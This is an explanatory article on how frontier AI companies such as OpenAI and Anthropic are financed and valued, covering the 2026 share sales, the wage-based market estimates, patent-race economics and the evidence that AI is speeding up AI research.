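# Why private investors race to build advanced AI, and who would buy it

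## How frontier AI companies are financed

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their competitors include Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. These companies' product is the trained model, a very large set of numbers that turns a request in words, pictures or code into an answer, and that can now do long office and programming tasks with little supervision. Customers pay by subscription or per unit of text.

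Building and running these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A developer has to commit to much of this compute years before it knows what customers will pay, and investors cover the gap between its spending and its revenue.

### Training a model and running it

To train a model, the developer processes huge quantities of text and other data on its chips, repeatedly adjusting the model's numbers to improve its outputs. The developer pays for this before the model brings in any revenue, and the cost is the same however many customers use it. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with every request. Training is like a drug company's research and inference is like manufacturing the pills, though inference is expensive and most pills cost little to make.

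Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimated that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that 60 cents of each dollar of sales went on serving customers. Anthropic therefore earned more from customers than it spent serving them, but training, salaries and other expenses left it with a loss of about $5.2 billion for the year. These numbers rest on press reports, and Epoch calls them "somewhat speculative". It had firmer figures for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai, which did not yet have many customers, spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025.

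The term "training cost" is slightly misleading, because most of the money goes on work other than the long run that produces the model customers use. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments, many of which presumably produced nothing useful. A developer that stopped all training and experiments could probably report a profit on inference for as long as its customers were content with an ageing model.

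### From donations to the stock market

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations. Donations could pay for researchers but not for the computing that larger models turned out to need, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Anthropic, started by seven co-founders in 2021, took investors' money from the beginning.

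Funding rounds then grew so large that private money began to look insufficient. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's accounts in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and counted $141 billion raised before the company sold any shares to the public. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before. Very few private funds can invest that much every year. The stock market can, because it draws on pension funds, index funds and ordinary savers. SpaceX and Anthropic both turned to it in 2026, and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027.

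### Who invests, and what they get

Founders and employees take part of their pay in shares, which they can sell for cash if the company lists on a stock exchange. At Anthropic, the founders also keep just over half of the ordinary shareholder votes through a special share that carries no claim on profits.

Venture funds buy shares in private companies, expecting most of these investments to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. They want the companies to grow and eventually go public or be sold. State funds also want a return, and may want access to the technology for their own country. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue led OpenAI's autumn funding round.

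Large cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing) and chipmakers are unusual investors because they sometimes accept worse terms than the public. Alongside its public sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They paid the same price as the public but got no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives their shares the same rights as the public's except in voting and conversion. They probably accepted these terms because all seven sell chips, memory or computing, and Anthropic is a very large customer for all three. Its commitments to Google's cloud alone come to about $121.3 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

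When a supplier invests in its own customer, it can end up paying for its own sales, which invites suspicion. The circular part of this sale is $26 billion of stock, which is small compared with the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend over about two decades, nearly all of it on compute. But *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, competitors and customers all at once. Anthropic warns that they could serve their own computing needs first, and could learn enough about its business to compete better against it.

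Public shareholders get one vote per share, though the founders can outvote them on most questions, and a claim on any profit the company may eventually distribute. They can also see a market price and sell at it on any trading day, which no earlier investor could do.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory need none of these people. Their parent companies pay for them, largely out of advertising.

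### Valuations and the share sales of 2026

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The price comes from the latest sale, which usually covers only a small part of the company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. The buyers therefore paid $65 billion for about 6.7% of the company (65/965), and the valuation applies the same share price to the other 93.3%.

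SpaceX went public first, raising $75 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The total later grew to $85.7 billion because the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy extra shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Investors were also buying a rocket business, so the sale is a poor measure of what they think AI is worth.

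On 18 November, Anthropic priced the shares in its public sale at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers took 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and the banks then used their option on another 147 million, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion. With the suppliers' $26 billion, the total came to $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who were selling, and the rest went to the company, before fees.

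At $83 a share, the valuation was near $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, and newspapers reported different valuations at that price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13.4 billion. The larger count is probably the "fully diluted" one, which adds shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' options. Comparing two AI companies by valuation requires the same type of share count for both, since the choice changed this valuation by $450 billion.

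OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion, which Fortune (2026) reported in early June as the company's last valuation. The new figure comes from a private funding round that OpenAI had already scaled back, and it became public through people who spoke to reporters, so it deserves less weight than a stock market price.

### The larger sum behind the developers

All of this is small beside what four established companies are spending. Capital spending is money for things that last for years, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' own forecasts for 2026 as they stood at the end of October:

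| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the money Anthropic raised in November would cover less than eight weeks of their spending. They pay for much of it with profits from older businesses, but it is starting to strain their finances. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before.

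Only part of the sum is a bet on frontier models, because it also includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's specialised AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. But much of the developers' money goes to the cloud giants as rent. The roughly $117.6 billion that Anthropic received in November covers about an eighth of its commitments, and customers or further investors will have to supply the rest.

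### What a prospectus is worth as evidence

Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from prospectuses. A company must file one with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, on a form called the S-1 before it sells shares to the US public. The prospectus contains the company's accounts, a description of its business, the rights attached to each class of share, and a long list of risks. Anthropic (2026) sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, published a 318-page version on 26 October, and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results.

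A prospectus is better evidence than an interview because, under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company, its directors and its banks over a material falsehood in it. Executives are less constrained when they talk to journalists or private investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue (for example, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier.

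In October, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had an "adjusted" operating margin of 11% on third-quarter sales of $16.8 billion, which would be a profit of about $1.8 billion. Anthropic's amended prospectus then showed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Both figures can be correct, because "adjusted" figures leave out costs that a company considers unusual, and Anthropic had $2.0 billion of charges that quarter for matching its employees' charitable donations. But only the filing showed the loss. Press figures can also be close to the filed ones. In May, Fortune put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion, and the company later reported second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year.

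Even filed figures need interpretation. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the company's debt to its lenders, and it must record the increase as a loss even though it has paid no cash. The quarterly accounts are also unaudited. The October version of the filing left the total of Anthropic's compute commitments blank, and from that same document Forlini estimated $542–567 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. The amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, some of which may be from contracts that Anthropic signed between the two versions.

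A prospectus exists to sell shares, and its opening pages make the case for buying. Its cover carries a notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents. The risk section is there to protect the company in court, so lawyers list nearly everything that might go wrong and rarely say how likely any of it is. Mowshowitz found much of Anthropic's text to be boilerplate. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. That is one critic's reading, but a company selling shares does have an incentive to present itself this way. The accounts in a prospectus are good evidence of what a company has earned and owes, but its forecasts of how large the market for AI will become warrant more caution because the company is using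 them to sell shares.

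## The argument that AI will earn a share of the world's wages

The very large market estimates in these prospectuses come mostly from the idea that AI companies sell work. An ordinary software company competes for its customers' software budgets. If a model can do a job itself, its developer can compete for the far larger sum those customers spend on salaries. On this view, comparing a frontier developer with Microsoft or Salesforce leaves out most of what the developer could eventually sell.

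Suppose a firm pays an accountant $80,000 a year and spends another $2,000 on accounting software. A rival software company competes for roughly that $2,000. A model that reliably does a quarter of the accountant's work is worth up to $20,000 to the firm. Its developer could charge $5,000, two and a half times the software budget, and the firm would still be $15,000 ahead.

### How investors and developers put it

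Venture investors were making this argument well before the developers went public. In *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024), the venture firm Sequoia Capital called the new business "service-as-a-software" and argued that its market was services, worth trillions of dollars. The venture firm Foundation Capital estimated the opportunity at $4.6 trillion the same year.

OpenAI wrote something similar into its goals. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In March 2025 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was considering charging up to $20,000 a month for an agent that could do PhD-level research. At that price the agent would cost $240,000 a year, which is extraordinary for one software licence but within the range of what a company might pay a senior researcher.

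Anthropic's version of this argument involves the largest figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was preparing to tell investors its addressable market exceeds $30 trillion. An addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Anthropic reportedly began with all the work its models could do, whereas most companies would begin with a category such as business software. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that the market for a product that writes code from start to finish "is essentially the labor market for that work output". Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* describes the figure as closer to a payroll than a market, and compares it with the combined yearly sales of the 191 technology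 companies in the S&P 1500 share index, about $2.4 trillion.

Several facts support the argument besides the size of the world's wage bill. Employers already pay these wages every year, so a seller does not have to persuade them to create a new budget. The same model can draft contracts, check accounts and write code, so one training run can serve many occupations. A developer can supply more of this labour by renting more chips, whereas a law firm has to recruit people and train them for years. SpaceX makes the same point in its prospectus, where it locates the value of AGI in "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence".

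Today's wage bill may not limit what AI could earn. When something becomes much cheaper, people usually buy more of it, and they want plenty of work done that they cannot afford at human wages, such as a second medical opinion on every scan or a security review of every small program.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

SpaceX has published the most detailed market estimate of this kind. It puts its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion a year and calls it the largest "in human history". AI accounts for 93% of the total, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Most of the AI share is $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", meaning software that businesses use.

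SpaceX names its sources but does not show most of the arithmetic. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, a newsletter analysis, tried to work backwards from the sources to the totals:

| Part of the market | SpaceX's estimate | What would roughly produce it, according to Cape Fear Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | A research firm's estimate for the space industry |
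| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 1.75 billion households paying $42 a month |
| Starlink mobile | $740 billion | 6.5 billion devices at $9.50 a month |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | About 126 million AI chips rented out at 2025 prices |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people paying just under $12 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 1.4 times the advertising revenue of Google and Meta combined |
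| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | The size of the world's "digital economy" |

The smaller lines are typical addressable-market estimates. They assume that almost everyone becomes a paying customer, except in China and Russia, which SpaceX excludes. Cape Fear Advisors traces the last line, which is more unusual, to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded by Saudi Arabia and five other countries. The organization measured all economic activity that digital technology enables or significantly improves, including online shopping, card payments, streaming, telecoms and digital banking. For comparison, the newsletter cites forecasts of $1.1–1.4 trillion for the whole business software market in 2030.

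SpaceX's estimate probably came from that report, though the matching numbers are only circumstantial evidence. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the report among 41 sources for its market data, none of which is a survey of wages or employment. If so, the best-known estimate of the market for AI labour does not measure labour. It also counts telecoms, cloud computing and online advertising twice, because each has its own line in the table and is already part of the total for the digital economy. A world total would also normally include China, which SpaceX says it left out.

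SpaceX also gives no year for the estimate, no share that it expects to win and no cost of winning it. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that taking 5–10% of the main infrastructure and connectivity markets by 2030 would require $850–900 billion of capital, and it could identify $200–275 billion of funding. SpaceX's description of the product is also inconsistent. It is developing a system called Macrohard with the carmaker Tesla to run entire business processes, which fits the wage argument. But elsewhere in the prospectus it describes AI as an amplifier of human minds and explicitly not a substitute for them. Such a product could still be valuable to employers, but they would continue to pay their workers' salaries.

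SpaceX tells investors not to place "undue reliance" on its market estimates. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, called the figure "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). According to the same article, the office-rental company WeWork claimed a $1.6 trillion market in 2019 and then withdrew its share sale, and Uber claimed $5.7 trillion, which amounted to nearly every journey in 175 countries. By contrast, Amazon's 1997 prospectus mentioned only the $90 billion world market for books. The size of a company's claimed market seems to be a poor guide to its future, whether the claim is large or small.

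Investors bought the shares anyway, paying roughly 96 times SpaceX's yearly revenue of about $18.7 billion (Sathiaseelan, 2026, *The $1.8 Trillion Question*). Much of that price was plainly for things the company does not yet sell.

### From wages to a valuation

Brunicki expects professional investors to treat a $30 trillion market as a mission statement and to build their own models of a company's cash flow. A very simple model is enough to see which assumptions matter:

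value = wages × share of tasks AI can do × share of the replaced wage the seller keeps × profit margin ÷ discount rate

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand. Dividing a steady yearly profit by this rate gives the value of the business today. At 10%, a business that will earn $1 every year forever is worth $10.

World output is about $111 trillion a year according to Axios and $120 trillion according to Nolan. The UN's International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that a little over 52% of world income goes to labour, including what self-employed people earn from their own work. That puts the world's pay at $58–63 trillion a year, or roughly $60 trillion. Anthropic's reported market would be about half of that.

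Now suppose AI can do 20% of this work, a share for which people are currently paid $12 trillion a year. If sellers charge a tenth of the wages they replace, their annual revenue is $1.2 trillion. At a profit margin of 30% they earn $360 billion a year, and at a discount rate of 10% those profits are worth $3.6 trillion. If competition forces the price down to 2% of the replaced wages, the value falls to $0.72 trillion, even though the technology is just as capable. The table adds a much more optimistic case and shows what each case would be worth today if the profits began only in ten years.

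| Case | Tasks AI does | Seller keeps | Yearly profit | Value if profits start now | Value if they start in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | 20% | 2% | $72 billion | $0.72 trillion | $0.28 trillion |
| Worked example | 20% | 10% | $360 billion | $3.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Broad automation | 50% | 20% | $1.8 trillion | $18 trillion | $6.9 trillion |

These values are for the whole industry. Anthropic at its offering price and OpenAI at its latest funding round are together worth about $2.75 trillion. An investor who thought the two would collect all the profits could justify that price with a 15% chance of broad automation, even if the shares were worthless otherwise, since 15% of $18 trillion is $2.7 trillion. At their combined spring valuation of about $1.82 trillion, the required chance was about 10%. An investor can therefore think the wage argument is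 probably wrong and still buy the shares, because shareholders can lose only what they put in, and the best outcome is large enough to make up for a high chance of failure.

However, small changes in guesses that nobody can check can turn a bargain into a terrible investment. If the profits are ten years away, the required chance rises from 15% to 40%. If Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers also take half the profits, it doubles to about 80%. But an investor who expects profits to grow by 4% a year forever divides by 6% instead of 10%, which makes every value in the table two-thirds higher.

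Nolan reports that Anthropic hopes for close to $200 billion of annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of its supposed market. With the same 30% margin and no further growth, those sales would be worth $600 billion, well under half of Anthropic's valuation at its share sale. The buyers were presumably counting on substantial growth after 2030 or on higher margins.

### How much of the gain innovators keep

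In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices, because competitors eventually copied most innovations.

Nordhaus's 2.2% can't directly replace the seller's 10% in the formula because the two percentages measure different things. The 10% is revenue as a share of wages, while Nordhaus's figure is profit above a normal return on capital, as a share of the total gain. In the worked example, the sellers' profit is 10% × 30%, or 3% of the replaced wages, which is already close to Nordhaus's average. The example therefore assumes less profit for sellers than the 10% might suggest.

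The size of the gain matters more. If AI did $12 trillion of work a year at almost no cost, the gain would be nearly $12 trillion. The innovators' 2.2% share would be $264 billion a year, which the formula values at $2.6 trillion. But computing costs money, people have to check the output, and in many uses AI only makes a worker faster. If AI saved 27% of the labour cost, the gain would be about $3.2 trillion and the innovators' share $71 billion, worth $0.7 trillion. The historical average share would therefore support today's valuations if AI is a nearly free replacement for workers, but only about a quarter of that value if it is a good tool.

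Nordhaus's figure is also an average over the whole economy, including many small improvements that nobody could patent or keep secret. Some innovators keep a far larger share of the value they create. Investors in frontier developers are betting that these companies will be among them, which is reasonable but needs an argument.

A deeper problem with using wages to measure a market is that a wage is the price of work done by people, and that price will fall once machines can do the same work cheaply. The $12 trillion in the example is what employers pay before machines compete for the work. Computers now perform calculations every second that would cost trillions of dollars if clerks did them by hand, but buyers pay computer makers far less than that.

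### Low and high growth estimates

The 27% saving comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who expects AI to have modest effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs on those tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of no more than about 0.66% over the decade.

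With Acemoglu's 4.6% and the other numbers unchanged, the valuation formula gives $0.83 trillion for the entire industry, less than OpenAI's valuation alone.

Other economists have used the same method and got much larger numbers. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel interpreted the evidence differently, so they used different inputs. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. That yearly median is about the same as Acemoglu's estimate for a full decade. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% over a decade.

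Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, considered a more extreme possibility in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). If AI could substitute broadly for human labour, the economy could add workers by building chips, and the extra output could pay for more chips. They concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Acemoglu's calculation cannot produce this result because it fixes the list of tasks in advance and treats AI as a one-off saving on each. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will remain a tool for certain tasks or become a general substitute for workers.

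Even explosive growth would not automatically make developers' shares valuable. The gains could go to customers, to owners of land and power stations, or to governments through taxes. Interest rates would probably rise, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. In the formula, raising the discount rate from 10% to 20% halves every value.

### How much paid work AI completes

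Acemoglu's inputs were based on the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and the share of tasks AI can do has since become easier to measure. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index to test AI agents on real freelance work. They collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay, worth over $140,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each agent got the client's brief and files. Human judges then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

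In November 2026, Anthropic published results in which its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. In 2025, some could dismiss the wage argument because agents failed at nearly all paid projects, but that objection no longer holds.

For a rough idea of what 41% might mean for the formula, we can combine it with an estimate by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) found that jobs people can do entirely from home account for 46% of US wages. If AI could do 41% of that work, it could do about 19% of all work by value, close to the 20% in the worked example.

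That is probably too generous a description of the present. Poorer countries have fewer desk jobs. Freelance projects come with a clear brief and a definite end, while an employee spends much of the week finding out what needs doing and getting other people to agree to it. A model that fails on more than half of its projects also needs someone to check them all, and that person's wages reduce the saving. But the index gives no credit to an agent that does most of a project well and spoils the end, even if a professional could fix the result in an hour. The best score has also risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

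The index does not measure the seller's share. The 240 projects cost clients an average of about $600 each. A client might pay a developer a good part of that if only one model could do the work, but a client with three capable models to choose from will pay whatever the cheapest charges. Fable 5.2 leads the next-best models in Anthropic's results, but developers have so far closed gaps like this within months.

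## The argument that the first to automate AI research will stay ahead

Some investors expect one frontier developer to eventually gain a lead that nobody can close. Their reasoning depends on automated AI research, which means using AI systems to build better ones. If a developer's models speed up its own research, a small lead could grow, and most of the money from automated work would go to one or two companies. Investors who believe this care far more about backing the eventual winner than about this year's profits.

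### How the research loop works

Building a frontier model takes engineers to write code and keep the chips running, and researchers to choose experiments and interpret the results. Once a model can do some of this work, its developer can run thousands of copies of it, and the staff get through more experiments each month. A few of those experiments produce something useful, such as better training data or a method that reaches the same ability with less compute. The developer uses these discoveries to train its next model sooner, and that model can take over more of the research.

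At the end of this process, a model would design and train its own successor without human help. Developers call this "recursive self-improvement", and they call reaching it "closing the loop". But research can speed up long before then, because engineers who direct AI agents already get more done than engineers who type all the code themselves.

### A three-month lead, worked through

Suppose two developers, A and B, are identical except that A starts three months earlier. Each generation of models is an equal step up in ability and takes 12 months of research at today's speed. If that speed never changes, A is always a quarter of a generation ahead.

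If research speed instead doubles with each generation, A's first generation still takes 12 months, but the second takes six months, the third three months and the fourth six weeks. The table shows how many generations each developer has completed.

| Month | A, constant speed | B, constant speed | A, doubling speed | B, doubling speed | A's lead with doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
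| 18 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22.5 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 23.25 | 1.94 | 1.69 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

B makes no mistakes here. It does everything A did exactly three months later, but three months is worth more and more progress.

By month 24, A would have completed infinitely many generations, which is impossible, so something must slow it down before then. If A gets stuck at the fifth generation, B catches up three months later. The loop by itself therefore gives A only a temporary advantage, though possibly an enormous one. To stay ahead, A would have to use those three months to secure something more durable, such as long contracts with customers or most of the world's new chips.

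### Who has told investors this

Anthropic made this argument in early 2023, when it was raising money at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained, it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023). According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

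The deck uses the plural "companies", so Anthropic may only have meant that newcomers would be unable to join a small leading group. A lasting group of leaders is more plausible than a single permanent winner, but it would be worth less to shareholders because its members would still compete on price.

After a close reading of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. This is weaker than the 2023 claim, because a company that needs to close the loop to survive may still not win by doing so, particularly if its rivals close theirs in the same year.

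Anthropic's own wording gives this reading some support. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research". According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling more capable models.

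凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amendment, reports that Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and on what it expects from its next models, and had not found that any existing model met the definition. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously been slow to notice when its research sped up, and said it does not intend to let Claude develop frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes possible. That intention conflicts somewhat with the business plan, because people who have to understand and approve each step will limit how fast the loop can run.

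In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and added that the company might fail completely. OpenAI has since written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, as *RSI Is the New AGI* notes.

Safe Superintelligence had even less to show investors, with no product and no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. If the whole industry is worth $3.6 trillion, as in the worked example on wages, a chance of just under 1% of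 capturing all of it would justify that valuation. Sutskever has emphasized new research ideas more than automating AI research, so investors were betting that the company would build superintelligence first, whichever method it used.

Some newer start-ups are betting directly on using AI to improve AI. The Information reported in 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million and Inherent $50 million to pursue self-improving AI, while Ricursive had raised $300 million for AI tools that design AI chips. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

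### Why a race for one prize can attract too much money

Economists studied races like this decades ago, with patents in mind. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled several firms trying to make the same discovery. Each commits money to research at the start. More money means faster progress on average, but luck decides who gets there first, and the first firm takes the whole prize. In a simple version:

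a firm's expected profit = prize × its own success rate ÷ (all firms' success rates + discount rate) − its spending

When one firm spends more, it raises both its own success rate and the total in the denominator, which lowers every other firm's chance of winning. The firm has no reason to care about that loss, so it spends more than the firms would choose if they decided together.

Say the prize is worth $100 billion, the discount rate is 10%, and each $1 billion of research adds 0.025 to the yearly success rate. With $16 billion of research, the rate is 0.4 a year, so the discovery takes two and a half years on average.

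| Who decides on spending | Total spending | Average wait | Expected profit of all firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of every laboratory | $16 billion | 30 months | $64 billion |
| Two competitors | $50 billion | 10 months | $43 billion |
| Five competitors | $77 billion | 6 months | $18 billion |
| Anyone may enter | $96 billion | 5 months | nothing |

Two competitors spend three times as much as a single owner would and finish 20 months sooner, which is too small a gain to justify the industry's extra spending. Neither firm can fix this by spending less, because that would mostly improve its rival's chances. If anyone may enter, new firms keep joining until none of them can expect a profit. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found a related problem in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980). Firms duplicate each other's research, so an industry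 can spend too much in total even though each firm achieves too little.

Investment that is too high for the industry may not be too high for society, because customers benefit from getting the invention sooner. Nordhaus estimated that customers received nearly all the gains from innovation. However, any harm that rushing does to third parties is a reason to invest less.

The model also assumes that the runner-up gets nothing. Patent law guarantees this for a patented drug, but no law stops the second company to automate AI research from selling the result. So the comparison with drug patents holds only if automating AI research makes a lead close to permanent, or if the winner can secure the customers and chips that rivals would need before they catch up.

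Investors are still funding AI developers that trail, as well as start-ups that have hardly begun, so they probably think the order can still change. If they believed that today's leads were already decisive, some would probably be withdrawing their money. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that when firms can see each other's progress and have little chance of leaping ahead, even a slightly trailing firm may give up.

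### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best-known measurement in 2025 found that AI slowed programmers down, which was evidence against AI speeding up its own development. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that programmers from the first study now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had refused to do some tasks without AI.

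Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, contains the most detailed figures from inside a frontier developer.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Writing code is only part of the work |
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
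| Researchers' estimates of their own output | Without AI | 4 times as much, March 2026 | Opinions of 130 employees |
| How much faster Claude made a small training program run | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the scoring |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than the researcher | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Only 129 cases, all chosen because the researcher had taken a detour |

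Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and expects that the real gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold estimate. METR's programmers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so a survey of enthusiastic users is fairly weak evidence. The training-program test is harder to dismiss, because a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make that program run four times faster, and Claude went from less than a fourfold speedup to far more in under a year.

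Claude has also run a research project with little help. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

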